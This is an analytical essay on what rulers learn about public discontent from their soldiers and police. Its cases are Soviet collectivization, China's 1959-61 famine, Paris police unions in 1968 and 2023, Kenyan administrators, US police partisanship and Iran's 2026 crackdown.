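The government expected the army to put down peasant resistance, but most soldiers were peasants. *The moods and behaviour of Red Army soldiers* (Melnychuk and Melnychuk, 2025) uses files in the regional archive at Vinnytsia to study units stationed in Podillia, in south-western Ukraine. The head of the army's political administration in Ukraine ordered units to report at least once every five days on how the men reacted to the campaign. Their political staff had to distinguish soldiers from commanders and Communists from others, and to sort the men by social origin. The order shows that the army's political leaders expected trouble and wanted to know which kinds of soldier it came from.

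On 30 January, the day of the Politburo's secret decision, the 24th Rifle Division's political staff reported that a considerable number of soldiers, including some from poor families, saw no point in repressing well-off farmers. The soldiers told each other that the poor had lived better before, when the kulak exploited them but a man could buy clothes with what he earned. They said that hardly any kulaks were left after the redistribution of land, so the government was attacking middle peasants. They predicted that prosperous farmers under pressure would stop sowing grain and make the shortage worse.

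A ruler could have used each of these remarks. The prediction about sowing had a precedent. By the end of 1920, peasants in European Russia were sowing only about three fifths of the area they had sown in 1913, partly in response to the grain seizures. The secret police's own figures from two years earlier support the claim about middle peasants. *The Rise and Fall of "the Extraordinary Measures," January-June, 1928* (Manning, 2001) shows that the police classed as kulaks only 452 of the 1,017 people they arrested in Ukraine during the grain campaign of early 1928.

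Communists had doubts too. In one regiment, thirty members of the Communist youth league declined to vote for a resolution supporting the campaign until officials forced them to. Someone in another regiment sent the speaker a note pointing out that the Soviet state had only two classes, workers and peasants, so in theory there was no kulak class. An officer cadet named Orekhov, a Party member of working-class origin, called the Five-Year Plan unrealistic and said that the workers wanted to remove officials who had turned into bureaucrats. When someone remarked that at this rate he would get as far as Stalin, he replied that he might. The Party expelled him.

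The soldiers heard from home through letters, visiting relatives and rumour. One father wrote that the authorities were evicting rich peasants and threatening to evict any neighbour who took them in. He feared that his own family would be next. Someone wrote to another soldier that officials had taken kulaks to the village council, stripped them naked and made them exchange clothes with a poor peasant. A third soldier learned that his father and uncle had lost everything and were on their way to an unknown place.

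Some villagers hoped that a son in uniform could protect them. One father, whom the authorities had taxed heavily and driven from his home, asked his son to plead with his commanders. Melnychuk and Melnychuk add that the censors stopped such letters, which the villagers could not have known. The government therefore learned about the villages from letters that the soldiers never received. Other letters did reach soldiers, since the 24th Division's staff complained that some men did not tell them what their letters from home said.

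### How far can anyone trust these reports?

For *Red Army Opposition to Forced Collectivization, 1929-1930*, Reese (1996) read reports in the Soviet army's central archive from every level of the army's political administration, from Party cells in small units to the chiefs of whole military districts, who reported to the Party's Central Committee. He found that company and battalion cells, and some regimental political officers, sympathised with Nikolai Bukharin's moderate policy of industrialising gradually and keeping private farming. Reese concludes that collectivization had thrown the army into turmoil and that the leaders were unsure of their control over the troops.

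He gives three reasons for thinking that political officers hiding bad news from their superiors was not a major problem. When he compared reports from successive levels, the higher ones agreed with those below them. Officers also faced harsher punishment if a superior discovered concealed trouble than if they admitted it. And cell secretaries kept sending very negative news even after their superiors had criticised them for not getting matters under control.

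The comparison between levels is direct evidence that filtering above the company was light, far below the 30% of bad news that each layer of officers lost in the invented example earlier. It cannot test the first step, from the soldiers to the cell secretary, and Reese says that any distortion would have begun with the secretaries. His point about punishment is also stronger for open trouble than for talk. An officer who hid a brawl or a refusal to march could expect his superior to hear about it, but nobody would catch him leaving out a few gloomy conversations. The secretaries' persistence after criticism is harder to dismiss, though it shows only that they passed on much of the bad news, not how much they left out.

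The reports also had a standard form. All but one of those Reese read began by declaring the unit's political and moral condition healthy, continued with "However", and then described its problems. The exception used the word "unhealthy". A staff officer who knew the convention could skip the first sentence, but one who only counted the units declared healthy would have concluded that almost the whole army was content.

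The Party cells were not a representative sample of the ranks either. Most soldiers were peasants, but in 1930 more than 58% of the army's Party members were workers and only 29% were peasants. About a quarter of the members were ordinary soldiers. Men in the cells had fewer relatives on the land than the average soldier and risked more by speaking out, so if even they had doubts, the ranks as a whole probably had more.

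American military attachés in Warsaw and Riga heard similar things from 1928 onwards. They reported unrest in the Red Army ranging from grumbling to mutiny, especially in Ukraine and the central Volga region. Reese notes that all their information was second-hand, but it matched what he found in the archive.

### Did the war minister ask 715,000 families?

In 1930 TIME printed a story that Kliment Voroshilov, the Commissar of War, had ordered the Red Army's 715,000 men to ask their families what they thought of Stalin's treatment of the kulaks and of collective farming. If the story is true, this would be the plainest case of a government using its soldiers to sound out the public. According to the story, Stalin was furious and warned Voroshilov by dismissing his deputy, Iosif Unshlikht, and moving him to an economic post.

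The story rests on unnamed correspondents, and no second source supports it. The orders from Podillia are evidence against it. Political officers there organised soldiers to write home together and explain to their families why the Party was right, and urged them to write to their village councils, naming kulaks and demanding their eviction. Foreign correspondents could easily have heard that the army was making its men write home about collectivization and misunderstood the purpose. The army was also publicly enthusiastic about collectivization at the time. *Soviet Proclaims Doom Of Wealthy Peasantry* (1930), a cable in the Manawatu Times, reported the commander-in-chief's announcement that 100,000 former Red Army men would go to live in the villages and help abolish private farming.

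Even proof that Unshlikht lost his post would not show why. The story is best treated as a rumour until someone finds the order.

If Voroshilov did give such an order, it would have amounted to a very large survey, reaching perhaps one peasant household in thirty-five. But he would not have got many honest answers. A farmer who had just watched officials evict his neighbour would hardly write to the army that he opposed the policy. He might complain to his son unprompted, as the fathers in Podillia did, but an official question would put him on his guard.

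### Why did Stalin retreat in March 1930?

On 2 March 1930 Stalin published an article in *Pravda*, the Party newspaper, blaming local officials for forcing peasants into collective farms. Peasants took it as permission to leave, and many did. The army's mood could have influenced him. Units in Podillia were reporting on the campaign by the end of January, and the district chiefs whose reports Reese read wrote directly to the Central Committee. Melnychuk and Melnychuk show that the authorities were counting on the troops to suppress peasant resistance, so evidence that the men sympathised with the peasants would have worried any leader who read it.

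But Stalin had plenty of other evidence of discontent. Manning reports that the secret police counted 2,581 incidents of rural unrest in 1928 and 12,763 in 1929, including riots, arson, attacks on officials, leaflets and illegal meetings. The Tsar's police had counted 3,228 in 1905, a year of revolution. In 1930 there were 13,754 mass disorders alone, mostly in the first five months. This wave of rebellion, which the historian Lynne Viola has described in detail, would have been reason enough for a retreat even if the army had been content.

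The claim that the army pressed Stalin to change course predates the opening of the Soviet archives. In 1956 J. M. Mackintosh wrote that professional officers had called on the government to modify collectivization, and that the commander in the Far East had won a delay for his region. John Erickson, in his 1962 history of the Soviet high command, dismissed reports of opposition among the generals as "unsubstantiated rumours". He accepted that the generals had private fears and knew what collectivization was doing to morale, but he thought they never protested collectively.

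Reese and Erickson could both be right on that point if the high command knew about the discontent and obeyed anyway, in which case the army informed Stalin without restraining him. Erickson wrote about whether generals opposed Stalin, whereas Reese's evidence of dissent concerns company and battalion cells and some regimental officers. Other historians can test Reese's reading against a 540-page collection of documents from the same archive, which Andrea Romano and Nonna Tarkhova published in 1996, and against Tarkhova's 2006 book on the army and the peasantry. Reese has shown that the Central Committee received bad news from the army, but proving that this news helped bring about the retreat would take a document in which Stalin, or someone close to him, gave the soldiers' mood as a reason. The Podillia files cannot supply one, since they come from a provincial archive.

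The soldiers could still have told Stalin what the police totals could not. A count that lumps leaflets together with arson shows little about who is angry or why. The secret police also had few officers in the countryside. In 1928 one officer often covered two or three rural counties, especially in Siberia. Above all, Stalin's circle had a ready excuse for ignoring complaints. When peasants wrote to Mikhail Kalinin and Aleksei Rykov, two leaders known for taking such letters seriously, Vyacheslav Molotov objected that many of the writers were kulaks posing as poor peasants. It was harder to say this of a conscript whose social origin was already in his file. The reports from Podillia, sorted by class as the order required, showed that soldiers from poor families objected too.

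Officials there found a way to discount those men as well. By the time Stalin retreated, the 24th Division had listed soldiers to expel. Its political staff first estimated that the army should remove about 190 men, then at the next meeting proposed between 230 and 340, or more if necessary. The targets included soldiers who spoke against the campaign as well as those from wealthy families. Party cells agreed that it was better to remove too many than too few, and political officers told them not to worry if some poor or middle peasants were listed. On 10 February the staff reported that units had compiled their lists within three days. The lists contained 190 names, the same as the first estimate, and a divisional commission still had to review each case.

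Melnychuk and Melnychuk conclude that open protests among the soldiers fell considerably, and they credit a combination of propaganda and political violence. A soldier who had heard bad news from his father that February had learned that he could be punished for repeating it. The staff could now report a calmer division, although the evictions were continuing and the soldiers' families were no better off.

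## What did the Chinese army learn from its soldiers during the famine of 1959 to 1961?

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, hoping to overtake the industrial powers within a few years. It merged China's farms into giant communes and had peasants make steel as well as grow food. Local officials reported grain that had not been harvested, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

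Most of the army's soldiers had families in the villages. Like the Soviet army's political staff thirty years earlier, the officers of its General Political Department tracked how news from home affected the men. They reported some of what they learned in a secret journal, the *Bulletin of Activities*, which they sent at irregular intervals to regimental commanders and more senior officers. The 29 issues in Cheng's translation run from 1 January to 26 August 1961. *Time* reported that some issues came from captured junks near the south China coast and that Nationalist spies had probably stolen others.

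The United States released the journals in 1963, and Taiwan Review's *News from the Mainland* (1963) summarised them at length. The magazine belonged to the rival Chinese government on Taiwan, and the same column celebrates guerrilla raids on the mainland, so its editors had a motive to pick out the worst material. But the journals did cover the subject, since *China's Secret Military Papers* (1964), an article in The China Quarterly, cites five issues by page on how the army handled letters and visits from relatives in "disaster areas".

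The Bulletin went down the chain of command, so each issue is good evidence of what the department knew on that date but only indirect evidence of what anyone told Mao. The editors also withheld information from their readers. They replaced the number of regular soldiers who had joined rebel groups with four X's, so a colonel could tell only that it was probably more than a thousand.

### Deaths in the family

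The army surveyed its men about their families. Of 60 soldiers it interviewed in Sichuan, 24 came from families that had suffered "calamities", including nine deaths from malnutrition. In Wuhan, 10% of the soldiers came from families with "unnatural" deaths. The two results are fairly close. If the nine Sichuan deaths were all in different families, 15% of the soldiers there had lost a relative, and with only 60 men the difference from 10% could easily be chance.

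The Sichuan survey probably understated the death rate. If each soldier had five relatives at home, nine deaths among 300 people is 3%, whereas later estimates put famine deaths in the province at roughly a tenth of its population. The survey may have covered only part of the famine, and some men may not have known of deaths at home or dared to report them. Soldiers' families may also have fared better than their neighbours. Even so, a commander who read these figures would have found it hard to keep believing in record harvests.

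Wang Dongxing's report on the Central Garrison, the troops who guarded the leaders, preserved what individual men said. It includes the guard who compared the peasants' food with what dogs used to eat. Another guard, Liu Ho-shan, said that the country had no definite plans and asked why people could not buy things. Time's excerpt also includes a question from commune members, who asked whether Chairman Mao was going to let them starve to death. That question reached the Bulletin without being softened, perhaps because so few officers stood between the guards and Wang.

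Wang did soften the report in another way, by opening with the claim that class struggle in the villages and natural disaster had caused "some unrest in thought" among some of the men. A reader who accepted this would have looked for hostile landlords and bad weather rather than for mistakes in grain policy. This opening could mislead readers more than the Soviet political officers' habit of beginning each report by declaring their unit healthy, which everyone could recognize as a formula.

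The soldiers blamed local officials more often than Mao. In one company, according to Taiwan Review, 5% of the men, or about half a dozen, held Mao personally responsible for the country's troubles. In March 1961 three soldiers in ten had what the department called "wrong" ideas about local Party officials. The two figures come from different groups, so they are not strictly comparable, but one would expect such a gap whether the men trusted Mao or feared to name him. Mao would have preferred the first explanation, which would have let him conclude that his legitimacy was intact and that bad local officials had caused the hunger.

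The army encouraged this conclusion. Its political officers answered complaints about the Party by blaming "reactionaries" among Party workers, which gave soldiers someone they could safely complain about. The more the officers repeated this explanation, the less they could learn from hearing soldiers say the same thing.

### More food did not calm them

The army first tried to improve morale with better rations, but this did not work. Many soldiers felt guilty about eating relatively well while their families went hungry, and they sent the food home.

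Chinese officers relieved their soldiers' own hunger, but the discontent remained, so much of it must have come from conditions at home. This was an unintended and crude test, since other conditions in the army were poor too. Still, it is better evidence of whether soldiers were unhappy about the barracks or about their villages than anything from the Soviet cases. The Kronstadt sailors, for example, had scurvy and no boots as well as hungry parents, so it is hard to tell how much of their discontent came from home.

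The department then tried persuasion. It held discussion meetings throughout the army to convince the men that life had once been worse, and it took soldiers on trips to more prosperous rural areas. One exercise was called *liang-i san-ch'a*, or two remembrances and three investigations. According to *China's Secret Military Papers*, soldiers recalled the sufferings of their class and their nation, then examined their own standpoint, their will to fight and their work. This gave a soldier whose mother was starving a reason to feel that his complaint reflected badly on him.

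Finally, the army helped soldiers' families. Local authorities gave them preference when distributing plots of land. Relatives could visit the camps and share the troops' rations, and soldiers could take food home. In February 1961 one general wrote that the regime had won what amounted to a war on the political and ideological front. In May the journals quoted Xiao Hua, the department's deputy director, as saying he had expected the soldiers' thinking to be "shaken seriously" that winter and spring. Judging by the journals, tension had fallen markedly by June.

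The relief was sensible and presumably saved lives, but by protecting soldiers' families from the shortage, it made the soldiers' mood a worse guide to the villages. A soldier whose parents had a plot of land and a sack of army rice might be content while the household next door starved. Some of the calm probably reflected real improvement, since Taiwan Review reports that food supplies for civilians had improved by May. But an officer who watched only his own men could not have known how far the improvement extended beyond their families. The army also posted more sentries and checked beds more closely that spring, so the men had fewer chances to complain unheard.

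### Soldiers among the villagers

The militia, a part-time force of armed civilians for which the army was partly responsible, lived in the villages and ate what their neighbours ate, so they were almost fully exposed to the famine. Yet in Hunan the authorities seem to have learned of the militia's discontent only after it was out of control. Disturbances broke out in six of the province's seven districts, and militiamen reportedly led them, killing Party members, wrecking communication lines and stopping military convoys.

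In December 1960 and January 1961 the army took away the militia's pistols and automatic weapons and left rifles and spears only to the most reliable men. It then sent officers to rebuild the units around trusted veterans, and by March it had 57,000 officers in the countryside. Their task was control, but they could also see for themselves what people were eating.

Ordinary soldiers also saw the villages for themselves. Another *Taiwan Review* article cites a *People's Daily* report of 13 November 1960 that three quarters of the soldiers in the Shanghai Garrison District had gone to the communes to bring in the crops. Other troops formed inspection teams to guard the harvest against the farmers. These soldiers could learn about conditions in the countryside without letters from home, although the authorities could choose which communes they visited.

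Seeing hunger did not always make soldiers sympathetic. On 14 November a company of railway engineers caught a peasant woman who had stolen seven heads of cabbage from its vegetable plot. According to Time's excerpt, the men hung her and her husband by the wrists from a basketball goal. Their platoon commander demanded 3,000 catties of cabbage, about a tonne and a half, for the six catties she had taken. When the couple could not produce it, he made her undress in the cold. The army later arrested and tried the commander. His division's political department wrote the case up as misconduct by soldiers, and the excerpt does not discuss why a couple classed as poor peasants were stealing cabbages.

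### Did the soldiers' news come first?

The Party was late to retreat from the Leap, but then moved quickly. Mao's *毛泽东文革前文字*, a collection of his texts from before the Cultural Revolution, lists a central instruction of March 1960 on strengthening the communal kitchens, where villagers ate together and could no longer keep their own food. As late as 27 October, Mao (1960), in *Dissemination Of The CC, CPCs’ Criticism*, circulated a provincial report on farm labour and wrote of the nation's "continuing leap forward". On 15 November the Central Committee ordered officials to correct the "five winds", its name for abuses that included exaggerating harvests and seizing peasants' property.

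The earliest army warning that Taiwan Review dates is from the same month, November 1960, when the army told commanders to expect more troublesome incidents. In December it called the situation "critical", and from January the Bulletin published its surveys of soldiers' families. Judging by these dates, the army's reports came during the retreat rather than before it, and then confirmed that the retreat was necessary.

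By then Mao was also receiving civilian reports, including the one on disaster relief in Xinyang. The Party relied on civilians again when it reconsidered the communal kitchens in the spring. On 26 April the CCP Central Committee circulated investigation reports on the kitchens by Hu Qiaomu, one of Mao's secretaries, with Mao's comments (*Transmitted by the CCP CC*, 1961). A month later the CCP Gansu Provincial Committee (1961) sent Mao a report on the same subject.

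This chronology may start too late, because the surviving issues of the Bulletin begin on 1 January 1961. An army report from the spring of 1960 would be missing from them even if Mao had read it. Soldiers' families were dying before November 1960, and it would be surprising if the department had heard nothing until then.

Mao's own guards may have known about the starvation almost a year before the retreat. On 26 December 1959, eighty guests in Zhejiang province ate a lavish banquet for Mao's sixty-sixth birthday. ChinaFile's *Unmasking the Monster* retells the account of his doctor, Li Zhisui, who said the commander of the guards, Wang Jingxian, told him it was shameful to eat like this when so many people were starving to death. Li's account is weak evidence because, as China Books Review's *Mao's Private Life* (2026) points out, he said he had burned his diaries in a panic and later reconstructed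 them from memory. But if he remembered correctly, the man responsible for Mao's safety knew about the famine and spoke of it to a colleague at a party Mao did not attend.

Routine civilian reports in those years were much less reliable than the soldiers' letters. According to ChinaFile's *The Worst Man-Made Catastrophe, Ever*, thousands of county officials in Shandong pledged to reach communism by 1960, and Mao called their pledge a poem that looked as if it could come true. Union College's *The Great Leap* (2023), a short introductory page, describes local officials who overstated the harvest to meet their targets, which hid the shortage. It also cites a team from the city of Jinan that investigated famine deaths in one township, so civilian officials could find out the truth when someone sent them to look for it.

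Soldiers had an advantage over local officials as sources because they had no harvest target to meet. A private could say that his uncle had died without admitting any failure of his own, as a county secretary did when he reported a poor crop. The private's officers had little responsibility for the crop either, although they did have to answer for his morale. This makes soldiers' families a useful check on harvest statistics, but not on policies for which the army itself is to blame.

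### What happened to Peng Dehuai

The army's most senior officer, defence minister Peng Dehuai, had already criticised the Leap in a letter to Mao in July 1959, during a Party conference at Lushan. According to Alexander's *The Great Famine*, Peng was one of only three top leaders who opposed the communes and the Leap. Alexander attributes his dissent to the demand that the army take part in civilian work, so Peng was partly defending his soldiers' time for training.

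Mao had called the conference to correct some of the excesses of the Great Leap Forward. After he answered Peng in a speech on 23 July, the conference turned to denouncing the Leap's critics. Peng lost his post as defence minister. The Party began a campaign against "right deviation" and pressed ahead with the Leap through the worst months of the famine. The contents page of the CIA's *The P.L.A. and the "Cultural Revolution"* calls what happened in the army a "small purge".

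The head of the army wrote this warning and Mao read it himself, so nobody had filtered it. It failed partly because the sender commanded the troops. When a private complains that his village is hungry, the ruler learns about the village, but when a defence minister makes the same complaint, the ruler has to wonder whether he is being informed or threatened. Mao treated the letter as an attack, and after that any officer who wrote about hunger risked being taken for one of Peng's followers.

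The department continued to make an example of Peng. *China's Secret Military Papers* records that the Bulletin of 7 January 1961, and again that of 18 June, accused him and two other generals, Huang Kecheng and Hong Xuezhi, of "representing the military line of the bourgeoisie", though it still called them comrades. The charges concerned how to run an army, not the harvest. Regimental commanders read them in the same Bulletin that carried the surveys of soldiers' starving families.

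Officers could nevertheless write frankly about hunger that winter, because the Party had already blamed it on local officials. By April the Bulletin was carrying material from Mao's campaign urging everyone to investigate conditions on the spot, which used an essay he had written in 1930 as one of its main texts. Mao probably changed his mind first, and this made it safe to pass news up from the ranks. That account would be wrong if issues of the Bulletin from the spring of 1960 contain surveys as blunt as those of January 1961, because the army would then have been reporting the famine while it was still dangerous to do so.

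## Do police carry public feeling as conscripts do?

Most of the Soviet and Chinese soldiers who complained about hunger had not chosen the army for life, and their families were still in the villages. Police officers usually apply for the job and mean to keep it. They also work among the public, while a soldier may go for weeks without speaking to a civilian. A ruler can therefore learn different things from police than from soldiers.

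| | Conscripts | Police |
|---|---|---|
| How they are chosen | The law compels them, sometimes by lottery. | They apply, and the state picks among them. |
| How long they serve | A fixed term, such as twelve months in Algeria. | Usually for a career. |
| Where they live | In barracks. | Mostly in their own homes. |
| How often they meet the public | Seldom, except on leave. | On most shifts, often when something has gone wrong. |
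| What they lose by speaking | Leave and liberty, until the term ends. | Promotion, income and perhaps a pension. |

The Paris police of the 1960s show how selection can skew a force's politics. According to *Le fonctionnaire de police face aux événements de Mai 68* (Bordelais, 2006), recruits aged between 20 and 30 sat a competitive exam that required no diploma. Most came from workers' or farmers' families, and few had dreamed of the job. They needed work or had a family to feed. They were a fair sample of ordinary France in social class but not in politics. After the Second World War the force had recruited mostly from the parties of the left. When the centre and right later came to power, they judged those men unreliable and recruited among their own supporters.

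A government that picks its police this way will hear more favorable opinions from them than from the public, and a later minister may not know that selection is the reason. A conscription lottery is harder to manipulate. Long careers also make a police force slow to reflect changes in society. During the student protests of 1968, most Paris policemen were over thirty, and many had joined after military service at the time of the Algerian war.

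Police live among the public, so they experience conditions such as food prices more directly than conscripts in barracks, who may hear of them in letters from home. They have more to lose by complaining, though, because policing is a career, while a conscript knows when his sergeant's power over him will end. Many police forces have unions, which can state a grievance on behalf of thousands of officers without exposing any one of them.

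### Watching the public and belonging to it

A policeman can convey public discontent as an observer of the public or as a member of it. Suppose the price of bread doubles. A policeman guarding a bakery eats in a police canteen, so the price doesn't affect him, but he hears the queue cursing the government and can report it. Another policeman works at a desk and meets nobody, but he buys his family's bread and complains to his sergeant about the price.

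Police officers' complaints about their own hardships and their knowledge of the public give a ruler different information, and he can lose either without losing the other. If he opens the canteen to all police families, desk officers will stop complaining about food prices, but officers posted at bakeries will hear as much from the public as before. If he moves officers to a new town every year, they will still pay for bread, but they won't know whether the loudest man in the queue speaks for the neighbourhood or shouts at everyone.

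People speak less freely around a uniformed officer, which limits what he can learn by observing them but not what he knows from sharing their grievances. He may also filter what he observes if he blames agitators for the anger on his beat. His own complaints are harder to interpret, because he may be angry about bread, as other people are, or about police overtime.

### How well should an official know his district?

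The political scientist Mai Hassan has studied how rulers manage this in Kenya. Her book *Regime Threats and State Solutions* (2020) covers the administrators who represented the state in the districts under three presidents over fifty years. Pearson and Hassan explain that leaders use their power to hire, post, move, promote and dismiss officials to get the conduct that keeps the leaders in office. The book's central idea is embeddedness, roughly how closely an official is tied to the people he governs.

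"Once administrators get to know a community", Hassan told MIT News, "it's hard to coerce them". Administrators get to know residents by, for example, going to church and the market with them. Short postings prevent these ties, but Hassan says they also harm development and public services, because officials don't stay long enough to learn things like whom to hire to build a school. The government probably loses information about discontent too, since an official who knows which builders are honest is likely to know which complaints are serious.

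Ethnic ties matter as well as time. In an earlier study, Hassan examined about 8,000 appointments of local security officers in the 1990s, when President Daniel arap Moi had to face competitive elections. Moi tended to send officers from his own ethnic group to swing areas and to keep officers from the opposition's groups out of them. He counted on the loyalty of his own group because they expected to gain most if he won. But he also most needed to know the public mood in the swing areas, and these officers were the least likely to share it.

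The local ties that would let an official warn the president of discontent also make the official reluctant to use force. A president who shortens postings wherever he expects trouble will therefore know less about those districts than about the quiet ones.

The Kenyan evidence shows where presidents posted people but does not measure how much less they learned as a result. An official sent from outside can still recruit informers. A ruler can also divide the work, leaving local police in place to listen and bringing in strangers to use force. Bordelais quotes a historian who explains that the French Fifth Republic created special intervention groups because it did not fully trust the Paris police. Such units may be harsher. *Does Police Militarization Increase Repression?* (Stavro and Welch, 2023) found that militarised police made killing and torture by the state more likely across 102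 countries. Once a government relies on such units, its survival depends less on how its local police feel, so it has less reason to find out.

### How American police differ from the people they police

The largest comparison of police with the public comes from the United States. Ba, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Political diversity in U.S. police agencies*, obtained staff lists from 99 of the 100 largest local forces, about 220,000 officers, and matched the names to a commercial voter file. They then worked out what these forces would look like if each force's officers were chosen at random from the residents of the area it covers.

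| | Actual officers | Random residents |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 32% | 14% |
| Democratic | 31% | 44% |
| Other or unknown party | 36% | 43% |
| Voted in the 2020 general election | 69% | 55% |
| Male | 83% | 49% |
| White | 51% | 38% |
| Average household income | $114,000 | $92,000 |

Police forces vary widely around these averages. The police of Birmingham, Alabama, closely resemble the city's residents in both party and race. In Rochester, New York, at least 55% of officers are Republican, compared with 10% of residents. A force can also match its public on one measure but not on another. The Los Angeles County sheriff's department is 7% Black in a county that is 8% Black, but 38% of its officers are Republican, compared with 21% of residents.

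Police differ from the public even when they live outside barracks. In Chicago and Houston, officers tend to live in neighbourhoods that are whiter, richer and more Republican than the city as a whole. Most Chicago officers who belong to a party are Democrats, but in every police district the officers lean more Republican than the people they patrol.

Ba and colleagues had officers' party labels but could not measure what officers think. Some of the labels are estimates by the company that sells the voter file, although the main result held up in nearly all of the researchers' checks. The labels still matter because, in a 2016 Pew Research Center survey of the general public, party predicted views on policing better than race or ideology did.

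An invented example shows how this affects police as a sample of the public. Suppose a new policy angers 60% of Democrats, 10% of Republicans and 40% of everyone else, and that officers are as likely to be angry as other members of their party. With the shares in the table, 45% of the public is angry, but only about 37% of the police. If the policy instead angers 60% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats, public anger falls to 30%, while police anger is still about 37%. A government that listened only to its police would think the two policies equally unpopular, even though the first angered one and a half times as many people as the second.

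Pollsters correct this kind of error by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, and a government that knew its officers' politics could do the same. The correction works only if a Republican officer thinks like a Republican resident, which nobody has shown. A one-party state would find this harder because it has no accurate register of who supports whom.

Superiors could not learn officers' opinions by watching how they behave. Ba and colleagues compared Democratic and Republican officers in Chicago and Houston who worked in similar places, at similar times and on similar tasks, and found few detectable differences in stops, arrests or use of force. They did find that white Democrats in Chicago made more arrests for violent crime than white Republicans, the opposite of the stereotype. Hume's warning that obedience can hide opinion seems to hold for the routine work of American police.

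The skew among police may come partly from who applies for steady, uniformed city jobs of any kind, and not only from who wants to carry a gun for the state. Wirsching (2024), in *Barriers to Representation*, followed the careers of more than 300,000 New York City employees and found that the fire and sanitation departments also lean strongly Republican, white and male.

### Paris, May 1968

French police unions publicly expressed their discontent during the largest strike in the country's history, which began with student protests. After a week of street fighting in Paris, the Prime Minister, Georges Pompidou, announced that the Sorbonne would reopen and that a court would consider an amnesty for convicted students. *Govt Bows To Students After Paris Riots*, in Papers Past, reported that this went far towards meeting the students' conditions. Police unions protested that Pompidou had disowned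 the officers who had been carrying out his government's orders.

By late May more than ten million people were on strike, and workers had occupied factories across the country. In a debate recorded by the Assemblée nationale (1968), the lower house of parliament, an opposition deputy told Prime Minister Pompidou that force had failed against the students and would fail worse against the workers. He asked how Pompidou could restore order by force after the communiqué from the federation of police unions. He called this only "a simple allusion", so he evidently expected the chamber to know what the communiqué said.

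*La classe politique prise de panique en mai 1968* (Dogan, 2009) draws on the memoirs of people who were in the Prime Minister's office. According to Édouard Balladur, then one of Pompidou's aides, the staff wondered whether the police and the army would obey orders. The mood of the police, then, mainly made ministers worry that their orders would be refused.

The government hardly needed police unions to learn that the public was discontented. Dogan counts forty opinion polls between June 1965 and April 1968 in which an absolute majority was unhappy with the government's policy. Even so, Pompidou admitted that he had not seen the crisis coming. The unions' complaint about being disowned was a professional one. The officers were angry that the students had won, so a minister who took the complaint as a sign that they shared the students' grievances would have drawn nearly the opposite of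 the right conclusion.

The government negotiated with the trade unions for 36 hours and reached an agreement, which the strikers rejected. It used soldiers to guard radio, television and telephone installations, moved tanks to the edge of Paris and put specialised infantry on alert. It seems to have taken these steps in case the police refused orders, but they do not prove that ministers acted on what the unions had said, because the police were also overstretched and the government feared that demonstrators might seize a public building on 29 May. On 30 May President de Gaulle called elections, which Dogan thinks averted a civil war. The Paris police stayed on duty throughout, and Bordelais concludes that an officer's politics had very little to do with whether he obeyed.

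The police were more useful as observers. The head of the Paris police, Maurice Grimaud, kept in constant touch with the radical student groups through their leaders, informers and spies, and Dogan says that Grimaud always knew their intentions. Those reports were private, whereas the opposition learned of the unions' public statement when the government did. They used it in parliament to argue that Pompidou could no longer rely on force, an argument that a mood report from a barracks would not have given them.

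### "At war" in 2023

On 27 June 2023 a French policeman shot dead a seventeen-year-old, Nahel Merzouk, at a traffic stop in Nanterre, outside Paris, and riots followed in many towns. On 30 June two of the largest police unions, Alliance and UNSA Police, issued a joint statement. They called the rioters "savage hordes", said officers were "at war", and warned that they would later be "in resistance" and that the government would have to take notice. The unions wanted better legal protection for officers, firmer sentences and more resources.

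The government learned from the statement how bitter the unions were and what they would ask for when the riots ended. It already knew about the riots, because it had tens of thousands of officers on the streets. Many French people no doubt agreed with the unions. But the young people of Nanterre were also part of the public, and the statement was evidence of their mood only in that it showed how distant the police were from them.

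## When does the mood of the ranks mislead a ruler?

The French police unions' statement of 2023 was a poor guide to the mood of Nanterre, because the officers had little in common with the rioters. Many rulers create this distance on purpose, since enforcers who sympathise with the public may refuse to shoot at it.

### Forces built to be loyal

The political scientist Sheena Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that a dictator has to choose between protection from his generals and protection from the public. To make a coup difficult, he sets up several competing agencies and recruits them from a narrow group he trusts. To handle mass unrest, he needs a single agency that recruits from the whole of society. He designs his agencies for whichever threat worries him more when he takes power.

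How a ruler organizes his security forces affects what he learns about the public. Greitens argues that agents in a divided, exclusive force are worse at collecting intelligence and have more reason to escalate violence. A unified, inclusive force can identify opponents early, put pressure on them quietly, and notice sooner when the threat changes. If she is right, a ruler who protects himself from his officers by keeping his forces divided and exclusive will understand his subjects less well, and those forces may kill more people partly because they don't know whom to arrest.

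Some of her cases fit this pattern. Taiwan put its security agencies under one coordinating authority after 1955, and Chile did so in 1977. In both countries state violence was high in the regime's early years and then fell. In the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos the agencies had no coordinator, and violence grew. But Taiwan had one internal security employee for every 132 people, while the Philippines had one for every 1,120. With more than eight times as many staff per person, Taiwan would probably have known more regardless of whom it hired.

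Greitens writes mainly about what agents find out about other people, rather than what their own complaints reveal. An exclusive force is likely to be a worse source of both kinds of information. If its members all come from the ruler's home region, they have few friends elsewhere to tell them things, and a drought elsewhere does not hurt their families. Better intelligence need not make a ruler more lenient, though. In Greitens's account, the ruler uses it to watch people and stop them before they act. A ruler who learns that farmers hate a levy may arrest their spokesmen.

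In a review that H-Diplo/ISSF summarises, the political scientist Joseph Wright objects that Greitens treats the dictator as the only decision-maker, when armies and police anticipate his attempts to control them and react. This also affects what the ruler learns, because officers who know he will break up a unit he thinks disloyal have a reason to report that their men are content.

### Iran's two armies

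Iran drafts young men and also keeps forces recruited for loyalty. When protests spread nationwide between late December 2025 and mid-January 2026, the authorities suppressed them with great violence. Max Margulies and Emily Stranger, in Good Authority's *Why Iran's conscript army didn't side with protesters* (2026), write that the government acknowledged several thousand deaths, while there were other reports of tens of thousands. By early February the government seemed back in control.

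All Iranian men have to do one to two years of military service from the age of 18, but some are exempted on medical, professional or family grounds. Until recently a man could legally buy his way out, and wealthier families still bribe officials. The conscripts' mood is therefore a better guide to discontent among the poor than among the better-off. Minority soldiers also have no officer of their own faith to complain to, because the law bars members of religious minorities from leadership positions.

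The government also has the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which it created after the 1979 revolution to protect the new regime. The Guards control the Basij, a paramilitary organisation that often recruits through the personal networks of intelligence officials. Protesters and others routinely accuse the Basij of most of the violence. Some online reports claimed that the government also brought in militiamen from Iraq. If so, Iran's leaders could not have learned how Iranian families felt from the mood of these men, who had no Iranian relatives.

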